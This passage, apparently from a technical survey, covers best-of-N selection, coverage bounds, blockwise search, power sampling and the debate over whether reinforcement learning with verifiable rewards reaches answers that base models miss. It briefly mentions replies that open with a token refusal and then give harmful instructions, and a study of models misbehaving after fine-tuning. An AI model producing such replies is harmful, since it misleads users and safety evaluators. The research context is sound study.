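In the help-desk example at β = 0.5, the two divergences are 0.41 and 0.29 nats. Half their sum is 0.35, which matches the rise in compliance from 10% to 45%. Earlier work described the gain as growing with the square root of the KL divergence, which is exactly true for normally distributed rewards. In general, the square root gives only an upper bound on the gain, and only under certain assumptions about the rewards.

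Monteiro Paes and colleagues used two tasks. In the first, Pythia-1B, a small open model, summarized Reddit posts, and a reward model of the same size scored the summaries. In the second, Zephyr-7B answered prompts from BeaverTails, a collection designed to draw out harmful replies, and a reward model trained on human safety preferences scored the answers. They varied N from 1 to 10,000. For comparison, they also trained with PPO, GRPO and DPO on each task, trying 13 to 18 combinations of settings per method and using the best runs.

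Best-of-N lay on or near the estimated frontier at every KL divergence, and the three training methods fell well below it. The table shows each method's largest gain in reward within the range of KL covered by the frontier.

| Method | Safety, Zephyr-7B | Summaries, Pythia-1B |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated limit | 2.764 | 0.387 |
| Best-of-N | 2.722 | 0.385 |
| GRPO | 2.117 | 0.282 |
| PPO | 2.084 | 0.214 |
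| DPO | 1.690 | 0.218 |

GRPO achieved about three quarters of the possible gain on both tasks. PPO did about as well on safety but much worse on summaries, where its two best runs were too noisy to include in the main comparison. The next best PPO run gained 0.187. Stiennon and colleagues found a gap in the same direction in 2020.

### How far the result goes

Monteiro Paes and colleagues chose average reward over win rate because a win rate can hide the fact that both replies are unsafe. For example, a reply that opens with a perfunctory refusal and then gives harmful instructions may beat one that gives them straight away. Sriraman and Block take the opposite view. They consider average reward somewhat artificial because most reward models learn from comparisons, which reveal the order of outputs but not a true numerical quality. This objection applies to Apple's safety test, whose reward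 model learned from pairs of replies. Average reward is easier to defend when the scores have a meaning of their own, such as points on a grading rubric.

A larger limitation is that the same reward model selected the outputs and scored them. The experiment shows how efficiently each method raises a given score, but not whether people would find the outputs better or safer. The comparison particularly disadvantages DPO, which trains directly on preference pairs without using the reward model.

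The far end of the frontier is also less informative than it looks. Reweighting 10,000 samples can't produce a divergence above ln 10,000, or 9.21 nats, and the safety frontier ends at 9.14. Near that end, almost all the weight falls on the highest-scoring of the 10,000 replies, which best-of-10,000 would also return, so some of the agreement there comes from how the frontier is estimated. The middle of the curve is better evidence, because estimates from 1,000 and 10,000 samples nearly coincide over most of the range.

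PPO and GRPO aim at the same ideal solution that defines the frontier, so their shortfall comes from how well they optimize in practice, and the result doesn't show that gradients are the problem. Monteiro Paes and colleagues suggest that the training methods may have used too few samples per prompt, or that the rewards were poorly calibrated. They also cite earlier work in which calibrating the reward closed the gap between reinforcement learning and best-of-N. Gradient training can also teach a model to imitate the best-of-N distribution, as *BOND* does. Both models in Apple's test are small by current standards, and the experiment doesn't show how large the gap would be for a frontier model with a well-tuned training recipe.

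KL divergence does not measure how much compute a method needs per query. A trained model produces its improved reply in a single attempt, while best-of-N has to generate and score N replies. Reaching the high end of the frontier took almost 10,000 samples per query, which Monteiro Paes and colleagues call impractical for deployment. A help desk limited to 16 samples per message can reach a KL divergence of at most 1.84 nats from the original model, so only the early part of the curve is relevant to it.

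## Selection cannot return what the generator does not produce

Best-of-N can make a reply at most N times as likely as it was in a single sample, so a reply the generator almost never writes stays rare after selection. Coverage, the probability the generator gives to the outputs people want, determines how many samples selection needs and whether drawing that many is practical.

### How many draws it takes

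The simplest measure of coverage is p, the chance that a single sample is good. If the samples for a prompt are independent, the chance that all N are bad is (1 − p)^N, so:

P(at least one good reply) = 1 − (1 − p)^N

| Share of good replies, p | Draws for a 50% chance | Draws for a 95% chance | Draws for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 5 | 7 |
| 10% | 7 | 29 | 44 |
| 1% | 69 | 299 | 459 |
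| One in a million | 693,000 | 3.0 million | 4.6 million |

For small p, a 95% chance of at least one good sample takes about 3/p draws. The same rule gives a rough test of coverage. If the help-desk firm draws 30 replies to a message and none is good, p could still be as high as about 10%. After 300 bad replies, p is probably below 1%.

At a temperature of 1, a language model gives some probability to every possible reply, so coverage is rarely exactly zero. But if a firm needs 3 million draws to answer one message, coverage is zero for practical purposes.

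Best-of-N returns a reply even when all the candidates are bad. An ordinary reward model cannot detect this, because it learns only from comparisons and its scores have no fixed zero point. *A Contextual Quality Reward Model for Reliable and Efficient Best-of-N Sampling* (2025) adds an "outside option" to the preference data, so that the reward model also learns whether a reply is good enough. The selector then draws replies in small batches and stops when one passes. In a test on the sentiment of film reviews, this reduced reliability failures by 70%. When tuned for speed instead, the method made generation over 22% faster on average.

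### Why the average is misleading

The help-desk example has so far assumed that every message has the same 10% chance of a compliant reply. In practice, failures cluster. If the assistant gets one reply to a difficult message wrong, it will probably get the next one wrong too. The same average can therefore lead to very different results:

| How the 10% average arises | 1 draw | 29 draws | 299 draws |
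|---|---|---|---|
| Every message has a 10% chance | 10% | 95% | almost 100% |
| Half have a 19% chance, half have 1% | 10% | 63% | 98% |
| One in five has a 50% chance, the rest have none | 10% | 20% | 20% |

With more than one draw, the success rate 1 − (1 − p)^N rises more slowly as p increases, so a higher p on easy messages raises the overall rate less than an equally lower p on hard messages reduces it. Any variation in p between messages therefore makes the overall success rate lower than the average p suggests. A firm should estimate p separately for different kinds of message.

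Results on language models fit this pattern. The usual measure is pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k samples is correct. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) cites a finding by Brown and colleagues that pass@k grows roughly in proportion to the logarithm of k on several kinds of problem with checkable answers. If every problem were equally hard, pass@k would rise much faster.

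Suppose instead that the success rates of different problems are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from one in 10,000 to 100%. A single sample succeeds 11% of the time on average. Ten samples solve 32% of the problems, 100 solve 56% and 1,000 solve 80%, so each tenfold increase adds about 24 percentage points. If every problem had an 11% success rate, ten samples would solve 68% of them and 100 would solve nearly all.

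These figures count a problem as solved when at least one sample is correct, but the judge still has to pick out a correct sample. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) analyses coverage and judging errors together.

### Coverage as a ratio

With graded rewards, there is no single class of good replies whose probability we could call p. Theorists instead compare the generator with the distribution they want, which is usually π\*, the exact solution of the KL-penalized objective. The coverage coefficient is the largest ratio between the two:

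C = max over x and y of π\*(y | x) / π₀(y | x)

In *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025) informally describe C as the number of replies one must draw from the original generator before seeing a high reward by chance, so a large C means poor coverage.

The coefficient cannot exceed e^(R/β), where R is the largest possible reward, because no reply gets a larger boost. The table shows both quantities for the help desk, with a reward of 1 for following the rule and 0 otherwise.

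| Original compliance | β | Compliance under π\* | C | Upper limit, e^(1/β) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.25 | 86% | 8.6 | 55 |
| One in a million | 0.25 | 0.005% | 55 | 55 |
| One in a million | 0.05 | 99.8% | 998,000 | 485 million |

In the middle row, C is small only because the target compliance is low. With that penalty, even the ideal solution hardly ever follows the rule. When the target compliance is near-perfect, C is close to 1/p, and the two definitions of coverage agree.

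### A lower bound that also applies to training

Foster and colleagues ask how much work any method needs to get close to π\*. In their model, a learner can do two things, and they count each separately. It can request a sample from a generator, and it can ask for the reward of a reply it has sampled. They consider two kinds of access:

- With a weak sampling oracle, the learner can sample only from the original generator.
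- With a strong sampling oracle, it can also sample from the model at any setting of its trainable weights.

Their main lower bound is, up to constants:

number of samples ≥ min(C, e^(R/β))

The formal theorem assumes rewards of at most 1 and a model with enough trainable weights. Under these assumptions, the exponent is 1/(2β). A method can avoid the bound only by querying the rewards of at least an eighth of all possible replies, which is infeasible for text.

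The proof uses a single prompt with one hidden good reply, to which the original generator gives very little probability. A changed model is likely to produce that reply only if its weights already point almost exactly in the right direction. The learner can try directions one by one, but the number of attempts grows exponentially with the number of weights. Or it can sample from the original generator until the good reply appears, which takes about C draws.

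The bound holds even with the strong oracle, so it applies to training as well as selection. It covers methods such as online DPO, which repeatedly samples from the model during training and updates it on the scored replies. The policy gradient has the same limitation. If every sampled reply scores zero, the average of the score times the gradient is also zero, and the weights don't change.

The bound assumes that the learner can only score replies it has sampled. A developer could get around it by having a person write the missing reply and training the model on it. The theorem also describes the worst case on a single prompt, so it excludes anything a model could learn from easier prompts. Whether reinforcement learning escapes the limit in practice is an empirical question.

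### Few scores but many samples

Rewards often take longer to obtain than samples. A person may need several minutes to judge a reply, and a proof checker may take a long time to run. Foster and colleagues show that a method can work with few rewards even when coverage is poor, but it must still draw many samples.

Online DPO has to draw more replies when coverage is poor, and it needs a reward for each one, so in the worst case the number of rewards also grows with C. A variant called XPO adds a bonus for exploring unfamiliar replies. The number of rewards it needs grows roughly as d²/ε² regardless of coverage, where d is the number of trainable weights and ε is the acceptable shortfall from the ideal. But its training objective is hard to optimize, and nobody had shown how to do this efficiently.

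Foster and colleagues' own algorithm, SpannerSampling, gets by with few rewards and has a guaranteed running time. It represents each reply by a list of d numbers, called features, and works as follows:

1. Draw many pairs of replies from the original generator. Ask for rewards only when the two replies in a pair differ in a way that earlier pairs haven't covered.
2. Fit a simple reward model to the rewards collected so far.
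3. Draw more replies from the original generator and accept each with a probability that rises exponentially with its estimated reward, disregarding estimates that are still too uncertain.
4. Ask for the reward of the accepted reply and of an ordinary one, then return to step 2.

The number of rewards does not depend on C, while the number of samples is proportional to C when everything else is fixed. The algorithm never changes the generator's weights. After learning, it selects each reply by drawing up to about C samples from the original generator and accepting one according to its estimated reward.

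Foster and colleagues also prove a limit on training methods that ask for rewards only on replies drawn from models in the trainable family, including online DPO and XPO. Assuming a standard conjecture about which problems computers can solve quickly, no such method can both ask for few rewards and run fast on every problem in their model. SpannerSampling avoids this limit because its filtered replies don't come from any one model in the family.

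These results cover a narrow class of models called linear softmax policies:

π_θ(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) × e^(⟨θ, φ(x, y)⟩/β)

Here φ(x, y) is the list of features, θ is the list of trainable weights, and the brackets mean multiplying the lists item by item and summing the results. Training can change the weights but not the features, which resembles fine-tuning only the last layer of a neural network. Foster and colleagues consider their lower bounds relevant beyond this class, but they designed their algorithms for it. They call the extension to general models perhaps the most important open question.

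The lower bound also applies to the help-desk firm, which has even less access than the weak oracle gives. SpannerSampling would be harder for the firm to use, because an API doesn't return features. The firm could compute its own features from the finished text, but the guarantee would then require the true reward to be a weighted sum of those features.

### Choosing the prompt and N together

Each prompt has its own distribution of replies, so rewriting the prompt can improve coverage. If stating the house rule in the prompt raised compliance from 10% to 50%, then by the same arithmetic the firm would need five draws instead of 29 for a 95% chance of a compliant reply.

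As with majority voting, the best prompt for a single reply isn't always the best one for best-of-N. Suppose Prompt A produces a correct reply 90% of the time on half of the messages and never on the other half, while Prompt B produces one 30% of the time on every message. With one draw, A yields a correct reply 45% of the time, compared with 30% for B. With ten draws and a reliable judge, B yields one 97% of the time, compared with 50% for A.

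Mahmud and colleagues treat each combination of a prompt and a number of samples as one option. Their method tests the options on example queries, discards the worse half and repeats until one is left. A batch of 32 samples can also be split into two batches of 16 or four of 8, so testing a prompt with the largest number of samples also tests it with smaller numbers. The method needs only finished outputs and a way to score them.

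The experiments covered six tasks, two of them artificial, with 20 to 48 prompts per task and up to 32 samples per query. The real tasks used Llama-3.3-70B as if it were a closed model. After subtracting the cost of the samples, choosing the prompt and the number of samples together beat choosing them separately by up to 25% and optimizing the prompt alone by up to 50%. In practical settings, the search found good combinations with as few as 5,000 model calls. Benefits diminished sharply beyond 16 samples. The method can only choose from a list of prompts that someone has already written.

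### Putting good examples in the prompt

Language models can pick up a pattern from examples in the prompt without any change to their weights, which researchers call in-context learning. Lei, Hsu and Chen (2026), in *Best-of-Better-N*, use it to tackle the coverage problem directly. They point out that no selection strategy can succeed if the generator gives negligible probability to high-reward replies. Their method has four steps:

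1. Retrieve high-reward examples that are relevant to the query.
2. Have the generator rewrite them in the format and style of the task.
3. Put the rewritten examples in the prompt.
4. Draw N replies and return the one with the highest reward.

The method needs a store of good examples but no access to the generator beyond its outputs. It reached 88.7% accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, and 54.4% on the harder MATH-500. Lei and colleagues report that the examples improve results for a given number of samples and reduce the number needed to reach a given result.

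Earlier work shows how much examples in the prompt can do without selection among samples. In *In-Context Alignment* (2023), an average of 9.4 retrieved examples let a 13-billion-weight Llama 2 model with no instruction training win 78.4% of its comparisons with a reference model. But *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* (Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2024) found that a method with three fixed examples did worse than instruction fine-tuning on the MT-Bench test, especially with more capable base models.

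Examples can also work better than instructions. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) studies models that misbehave in one setting after fine-tuning on good behaviour in another. On a privacy task, instructing the models to distinguish carefully between contexts helped only modestly. Examples of good behaviour from the affected setting almost eliminated the problem across three tasks, except for Llama-3-8B on a task about gender equality.

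*CritICL* (Zhu, 2026) collects typical mistakes from weaker models in the same family and puts critiques of them in the stronger model's prompt. This method matched or beat approaches that use extra computation when answering, with far fewer generations.

Reasoning models are an exception. Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *From Harm to Help*, gave them high-quality worked solutions from DeepSeek-R1 and found that adding more examples consistently lowered accuracy. They attribute this partly to examples worded much like the new question, which can mislead the model. The strongest closed models now reason before answering, so a customer should check that examples raise p before paying to include them in every request.

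### Revising after feedback

Best-of-N draws each reply independently, so it can repeat the same mistake N times. A customer can instead return a failed reply to the generator with its score or a criticism and ask for another attempt. This requires only a longer prompt and a judge that gives informative feedback.

Suppose the help desk's first reply follows the rule 10% of the time, and pointing out the mistake raises the chance to 50% on each retry. Five attempts then succeed 94% of the time, compared with 41% for five independent draws. If the feedback doesn't change the chance of success, revision succeeds no more often than independent sampling, and it is slower because each attempt must wait for the previous one.

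Kaneko and Baldwin (2026), in *In-Context Learning as Implicit Policy Gradient*, propose a reason why including scored samples in the prompt can help. Attention, the part of a language model that combines information from earlier tokens, can weight those samples by their scores. They prove that, with particular weights, this calculation has the same structure as REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient method. The proof shows that attention can do this calculation but leaves open whether trained models do. They also derive an upper bound on how far scored samples can move the generator, measured in KL divergence.

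*SAIL* (Kuroki, 2026) has a model propose a robot's complete movement and then refine it repeatedly. A vision-language model scores each attempt and gives feedback on individual steps, and a search procedure decides which attempt to refine next. Across six manipulation tasks, more computation consistently improved the success rate, which reached 95% on complex tasks. The system also retrieves successful movements from an archive, so revision alone doesn't explain these results.

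### Searching block by block

A long reply can be rare even when each part of it is common. Suppose a solution has 20 steps and the generator gets each one right half the time. A fully correct solution then appears about once in a million attempts, and a 95% chance of finding one takes around 3 million replies. If a judge could check each step as it appeared, sampling nine candidates per step would give a 96% chance of a correct solution and generate as much text as nine complete replies.

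Foster and colleagues make the same point with a per-token coverage coefficient, the largest ratio between π\* and π₀ at any step. This coefficient can be 2 or less while the coefficient for a complete reply of H tokens is at least 2^H. The number of samples their algorithm needs depends on the smaller coefficient, but the result requires assuming that the ideal distribution has a suitable step-by-step form.

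*Adaptive Blockwise Search* (Quamar, Areeb and colleagues, 2025) presents a practical version, AdaSearch, based on the idea that the beginning of a reply matters most. AdaSearch divides the reply into blocks of equal length, draws several candidates for the first block, keeps the highest-scoring one and continues from there. It draws more candidates for earlier blocks, so for four blocks it might draw six, three, two and one instead of three for each.

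Quamar and colleagues compared AdaSearch with best-of-30 at equal computation, using eight open models and four datasets. GPT-4.1 judged whether each method's replies beat those of the unmodified model. AdaSearch had the higher win rate in 31 of the 32 model-dataset pairings. Its largest lead was on GSM8K with Mistral-7B, where it won 77.2% of comparisons and best-of-30 won 53.7%. The exception was GSM8K with Pythia-6.9B, where AdaSearch won 19.1% and best-of-30 won 21.7%.

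Keeping only one candidate per block is risky because a promising opening can lead to a poor reply, and the method can't go back. The method also requires a reward model that can score unfinished text and a generator that will continue a partial reply. The latter requirement rules out Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2. A customer of those models could ask for a long answer in parts and select among versions of each part, but could not control the search within a single reply.

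## Whether gradient training reaches answers that sampling misses

Foster and colleagues' worst-case bound does not settle whether real training runs, which cover thousands of prompts, can reach answers that would not appear in any practical number of samples.

Researchers have studied this question mainly in mathematics and programming, where a verifier can check the result. They start with a base model and train it using reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Some argue that RLVR gives the model solutions that the base model would practically never sample, while others argue that it only makes solutions more likely that the base model already produces occasionally.

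The dispute is about realistic numbers of attempts, usually between 64 and 1,024. If training only makes existing solutions more likely, someone with a perfect judge and that many samples can get the same answers from the base model. If training adds solutions, the trained model can produce answers that selecting among the base model's samples would miss.

### Base models catch up at large k

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared base models with their RLVR-trained versions on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. They drew n samples per problem, counted the c correct ones, and calculated the chance that k of the n samples, picked at random, would include a correct one:

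pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. If one of four samples is correct, pass@2 is 1 − 3/6, or 50%.

The trained models were ahead at k = 1, but the base models caught up when k reached the tens or hundreds. On Omni-MATH, a set of competition problems, GRPO raised Qwen2.5-7B's pass@1 from 10.2% to 25.1%, but pass@256 fell from 69.1% to 68.3%. Tripling the number of training steps raised pass@1 to 28.3% and lowered pass@256 to 63.9%.

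Yue and colleagues conclude that base models consistently surpass the trained ones at large k, but their tables better support the weaker claim that base models catch up. Three of the six training algorithms they ran on Omni-MATH matched or slightly beat the base model at k = 256, and all six did on the easier MATH-500.

The trained models and their base models also solved mostly the same problems. On the 2024 AIME, an American school mathematics competition, one base model solved 23 of the 30 problems, including all 19 that its trained version solved. On a set of about 50 programming problems, another base model solved 23, including 19 of the 20 that its trained version solved.

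By contrast, distillation, which trains a model on a stronger model's written solutions, raised the pass@k curve at every k that Yue and colleagues plotted. This fits Foster and colleagues' theory, whose lower bound does not apply when another source supplies the missing answer.

### Lucky guesses

AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. Random guessing has a 23% chance of getting a given problem right at least once in 256 attempts, and a 64% chance in 1,024 attempts. A base model's pass@k at large k may therefore include lucky guesses.

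*Beyond Pass@k* (2025) proposes counting a problem as solved only if at least a share τ of the samples is correct, which excludes rare guesses. This is a useful test of reliability, but it also excludes the rare correct solutions that selection with a good verifier relies on.

In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) count a sample only if its answer is correct and a second language model approves the reasoning. On this measure, called CoT-Pass@K, a trained 32-billion-parameter model beat its base model at every K up to 1,024.

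They also prove that GRPO favours sound reasoning even though its rewards depend only on the final answer. Suppose 20% of a model's attempts use sound reasoning, and that sound reasoning leads to the right answer 90% of the time and unsound reasoning 10% of the time. The average reward is then 0.26. GRPO scores each attempt by how many standard deviations its reward is above or below the group's average, so attempts with sound reasoning score +1.46 on average and the others −0.36. But the proof applies only to groups in which some attempts succeed. It shows that training makes sound reasoning more common where it already occurs, which is compatible with either side of the dispute.

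The weakness of CoT-Pass@K is that the model checking the reasoning can miss errors. Taşaltı, Hüdaverdi and Semedo (2026), in *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?*, changed one number in the middle of each of 720 correct solutions, leaving the final answer correct. Three judge models, including the one Wen and colleagues used, approved 92% to 98% of the altered solutions, about the same share as of the originals. CoT-Pass@K still differed from ordinary pass@k by an average of 19.7 points on models of the generation Wen and colleagues tested, but by only 4.1 points on newer ones.

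Manual checks offer better evidence. Yue and colleagues read the base model's correct answers to grade-school problems it got right less than 5% of the time. For 24 of the 25 problems, at least one answer had correct reasoning. The same was true for five of six similarly hard AIME problems, excluding one unclear case. *From Trial-and-Error to Improvement* (2025) also reports that valid reasoning supported most correct answers in a manual check of random outputs. Base models also catch up on programming problems, where passing every unit test by luck is nearly impossible. Guessing inflates pass@k on some tests but doesn't fully explain why base models catch up.

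### When every attempt fails

A second reply to Yue and colleagues is that their training runs were too short or their tasks too familiar. Wen and colleagues cite a study in which training improved pass@k for k up to 1,024, with a lasting lead on recent programming problems. They also cite a study in which results on complex puzzles differed from those on mathematics.

A problem on which every attempt fails contributes nothing to a GRPO update. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tried to fix this by repeating three steps:

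1. Sample up to 256 answers per problem to find those that the model solves rarely or never.
2. Fine-tune the model on a teacher's worked solutions to 20 of these problems.
3. Run GRPO on a range of problems that includes the hardest ones.

After three rounds, pass@256 was 9.8 percentage points higher than the base models', averaged over five models and three mathematics tests. Ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5 points. The result shows that training combined with a small amount of outside help can extend the range of problems a model can solve. It doesn't show that reinforcement learning alone can do this, because the teacher's solutions came from outside the model.

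### What training fixed on easier problems

Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, published in September, tested directly whether the base model could already solve the problems that training fixed. They found 29 problems in GSM8K that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B got wrong when it always took the most likely token, and that it got right after reinforcement learning. They then drew 64 samples from the base model for each problem:

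| Samples per problem | 1 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the 29 problems solved | 23.5% | 60% | 78% | 91% | 97% | 100% |

On these problems, training only raised the probability of answers the base model could already produce. But they are grade-school problems that the base model solved almost a quarter of the time in one attempt, so the test is weak evidence about harder ones.

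Du and colleagues also looked at what training had changed inside a related model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. They used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a network's internal activity into features that people can interpret. The features that training strengthened mostly concerned layout, such as the start of a new step or the marks around a formula.

Much of the measured gain came from formatting too. The reward required the answer to appear inside a special wrapper. Training raised accuracy under that rule from 5.0% to 17.5%, but accuracy regardless of format rose only from 27.5% to 30.8%. Strengthening the same features in the base model, without training, gave 19.2% under the rule and 33.3% regardless of format. Someone selecting among the base model's answers could get most of this gain by using a checker that ignores the wrapper.

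Putting worked examples in the prompt also gave the base model some of the accuracy gained from training. On GSM8K, the examples raised its accuracy from 39.6% to 74.8%, close to the trained model's 76.0% without examples. On the harder MATH-500, they raised it from 36.0% to 45.2%, well short of the trained model's 61.4%.

After 2,000 more training steps at a constant learning rate, accuracy rose from 30.0% to 40.8%, counting correct answers in any format. Du and colleagues call this a modest but genuine gain in reasoning. But they measured accuracy on a single attempt and don't report pass@k for the longer run, so the model may have learned to solve new problems or become more reliable on ones it could already solve.

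### A few decisions on hard problems

In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) used much harder problems, the 120 from the AIME competitions of 2022 to 2025. GRPO raised Qwen3-4B-Base's single-attempt accuracy on them from 10.0% to 19.3%. To find out where the gain came from, they ran the base and trained models on the same text. They took the next token from the trained model wherever the two models' most likely tokens differed, and sampled from the base model everywhere else.

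Only about 4% of the tokens came from the trained model, but accuracy rose to 18.4%. That increase was 90.5% of the gain from training (95% interval, 77% to 109%). Each token from the trained model also affects what the base model writes next. The average answer grew from 3,248 tokens to 6,217, almost as long as the trained model's.

The trained model usually opened with "Alright", and forcing only this first word on the base model raised its accuracy to 13.2%, accounting for 35% of the gain. The later borrowed tokens added another 5.2 points. Most of the changes in successful answers were to ordinary words, and simple rules could not reproduce their effect. A rule that inserted "Wait" at fixed kinds of places, to imitate the trained model's self-checking, cut accuracy to 4.5%.

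In a separate run, Zhang and colleagues drew hundreds of samples per problem:

| Share of problems solved with k attempts | k = 1 | k = 4 | k = 16 | k = 64 | k = 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.3% | 20.8% | 31.0% | 43.3% | 61.6% |
| Trained model | 19.8% | 29.6% | 39.4% | 51.9% | 61.4% |
| Base model with borrowed tokens | 19.0% | 29.7% | 41.7% | 54.7% | 67.5% |

Up to k = 16 attempts, the base model needs roughly four times as many attempts as the trained model to solve the same share of problems. Its answers are about half as long, so it needs about twice as many tokens. The trained model's lead is gone by 256 attempts, as Yue and colleagues would predict.

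The combined system solved more problems than either model at k = 256. Its lead over the trained model is statistically significant, but its lead over the base model falls just short of significance. The result suggests that the trained model's pass@k understates the value of what it learned, because training also made its answers less varied. Zhang and colleagues say the result doesn't prove that training creates solutions the base model lacks.

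A help-desk firm couldn't borrow tokens this way, since the method needs the next-token probabilities of both models. The firm probably wouldn't be sampling from a base model either, because commercial assistants have usually been trained with reinforcement learning. That training helps at the sample sizes a firm can afford, since the trained model in this test was still eight points ahead at 16 attempts.

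### Predicting what training can do

Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, published in November, argues that the effect of training depends on what the base model can already do. The framework uses two measurements. Full-solution support is how often the base model produces a complete correct solution within a feasible number of samples. Primitive coverage is how well it carries out each required skill when asked for that skill alone. Qu distinguishes three situations:

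- If both are high, training makes existing solutions likelier.
- If the model has the skills but rarely combines them, training can teach the combination, provided that some attempts succeed.
- If the skills are missing too, the model needs other training first.

Qu tested this with two operations on strings of five digits. One moves the first digit to the end, so 12345 becomes 23451. The other adds three to the first digit, so 23451 becomes 53451. Each problem required two to four operations, including both kinds. Qu gave small language models different amounts of supervised practice, drew 64 samples for each of 150 test problems, and then trained every model with the same GRPO procedure. The table shows some of the results, averaged over three training runs.

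| Model and supervised practice | pass@1 before GRPO | pass@64 before | pass@1 after | pass@64 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, one operation only | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, both, never combined | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-1B, both, never combined | 0% | 0% | 47.6% | 50.0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, both, and 100 combined examples | 6.4% | 18.0% | 45.2% | 48.2% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, both, and 300 combined examples | 75.1% | 89.3% | 98.8% | 100% |

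Qwen3-1.7B carried out each operation almost perfectly, but GRPO couldn't teach it to combine them until supervised training had let it succeed sometimes. After supervised training on 100 examples, GRPO raised pass@64 from 18.0% to 48.2%, so the model learned to solve problems it previously couldn't solve in 64 attempts.

The Gemma result is the strongest evidence here that training can reach answers that sampling misses. All 9,600 samples on the test problems failed before GRPO, yet the trained model solved almost half of the problems in one attempt. The training logs show that the model had solved 6 of 2,000 training prompts at least once in 64 samples before GRPO. GRPO worked because it could reinforce those rare successes and apply the result to other problems. Best-of-N treats each prompt separately, so a success on one doesn't help with the next.

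The Gemma result also shows a weakness in the framework, because zero support on the test problems would have predicted no improvement. Skill measurements were misleading in other cases too, where models failed almost every test of the second operation alone but used it correctly in combinations and improved under GRPO. Qu accepts that the study hasn't shown that measuring skills improves the prediction over measuring full-solution support alone. The models and the task are also far simpler than those the dispute is usually about.

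### Power sampling

If training mainly makes a base model's existing solutions likelier, a better sampling method might achieve the same effect without changing the weights. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, proposed one that needs neither training nor a judge. It aims to draw each complete reply with a probability proportional to a power of its original probability:

π_α(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x)^α, with α greater than 1

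Raising the generator's probabilities to a power α > 1 and renormalizing makes likely replies more likely and unlikely ones rarer. The resulting distribution is the exact solution of the KL-penalized objective when the reward is the generator's own log-probability and the penalty weight is β = 1/(α − 1).

Lowering the temperature differs from power sampling because it sharpens one token at a time. Suppose a model has one reply that starts with "Yes", with a probability of 40%, and three that start with "No", with 20% each. A temperature of 0.5 squares the probabilities of the first word, which makes "No" more likely, by 69% to 31%. Power sampling with α = 2 squares the probabilities of whole replies, which makes "Yes" more likely, by 57% to 43%, because the most likely reply starts with it.

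Nobody can calculate the power of every possible reply, so Karan and Du approximate the target by repeated resampling:

1. Generate the next block of 192 tokens.
2. Pick a random position anywhere in the text so far and regenerate everything after it.
3. Compare the probabilities of the old and new versions, and decide at random whether to keep the new one, with better odds if it is likelier.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 ten times, then return to step 1 until the reply is complete.

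In step 3, the chance of keeping the new version y′ in place of y is the smaller of 1 and this ratio:

[π₀(y′)^α × q(y | y′)] / [π₀(y)^α × q(y′ | y)]

Here q(y′ | y) is the probability of proposing y′ when the current version is y. The method therefore needs log-probabilities and the ability to continue from the middle of a reply, so a customer who receives only finished outputs can't use it.

Karan and Du used α = 4 and compared the results with GRPO training on mathematics problems. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the accuracies were as follows.

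| Method | MATH-500 | HumanEval (programming) | GPQA (science) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 49.6% | 32.9% | 27.8% |
| Low temperature | 69.0% | 51.2% | 35.3% |
| Power sampling | 74.8% | 57.3% | 38.9% |
| GRPO | 78.5% | 53.7% | 39.9% |

Power sampling came close to GRPO on mathematics and science and beat it on programming, while generating about nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling. However, lowering the temperature accounted for more than three quarters of its gain on MATH-500. Its largest lead over GRPO was 59.8 points, on HumanEval with Phi-3.5-mini, where GRPO training had made the model worse at programming.

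Zhang and colleagues tested power sampling on Qwen3-4B-Base with the same α and number of resampling steps, and a limit of 8,192 tokens. On MATH-500, it beat ordinary sampling at a temperature of 0.6 by 2.4 points. That is close to the three to eight points by which it beat low-temperature sampling in Karan and Du's tests, but less than a fifth of the gain from GRPO. On AIME, power sampling did not consistently help. In the table, greedy decoding means always taking the most likely token.

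| Problems | Greedy decoding | Ordinary sampling | Power sampling | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2022–2024 | 11.1% | 10.0% | 10.0% | 18.1% |
| AIME 2025 | 13.3% | 9.6% | 13.8% | 22.9% |

On the 30 problems from 2025, power sampling beat ordinary sampling but only about equalled greedy decoding, which takes far less compute. On the larger Qwen3-8B, it did worse than either method on the 2024 and 2025 problems. Long answers seem to be part of the problem. On AIME, the share of replies with no final answer rose from 12.2% under ordinary sampling to 22.4% under power sampling, and the share that ended in repetition roughly doubled. These tests used only one group of settings, so a better version of power sampling may improve on these results.

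According to Zhang and colleagues, one group has since changed where the sampler restarts, another has shown that sharpening can make majority voting less accurate, and a third has found that best-of-N recovers most of power sampling's gains.

### Finding an answer and picking it out

Pass@k in effect assumes a perfect judge. Yue and colleagues chose it because they wanted to measure what a model can reach, whether or not anyone could identify the right answer in practice.

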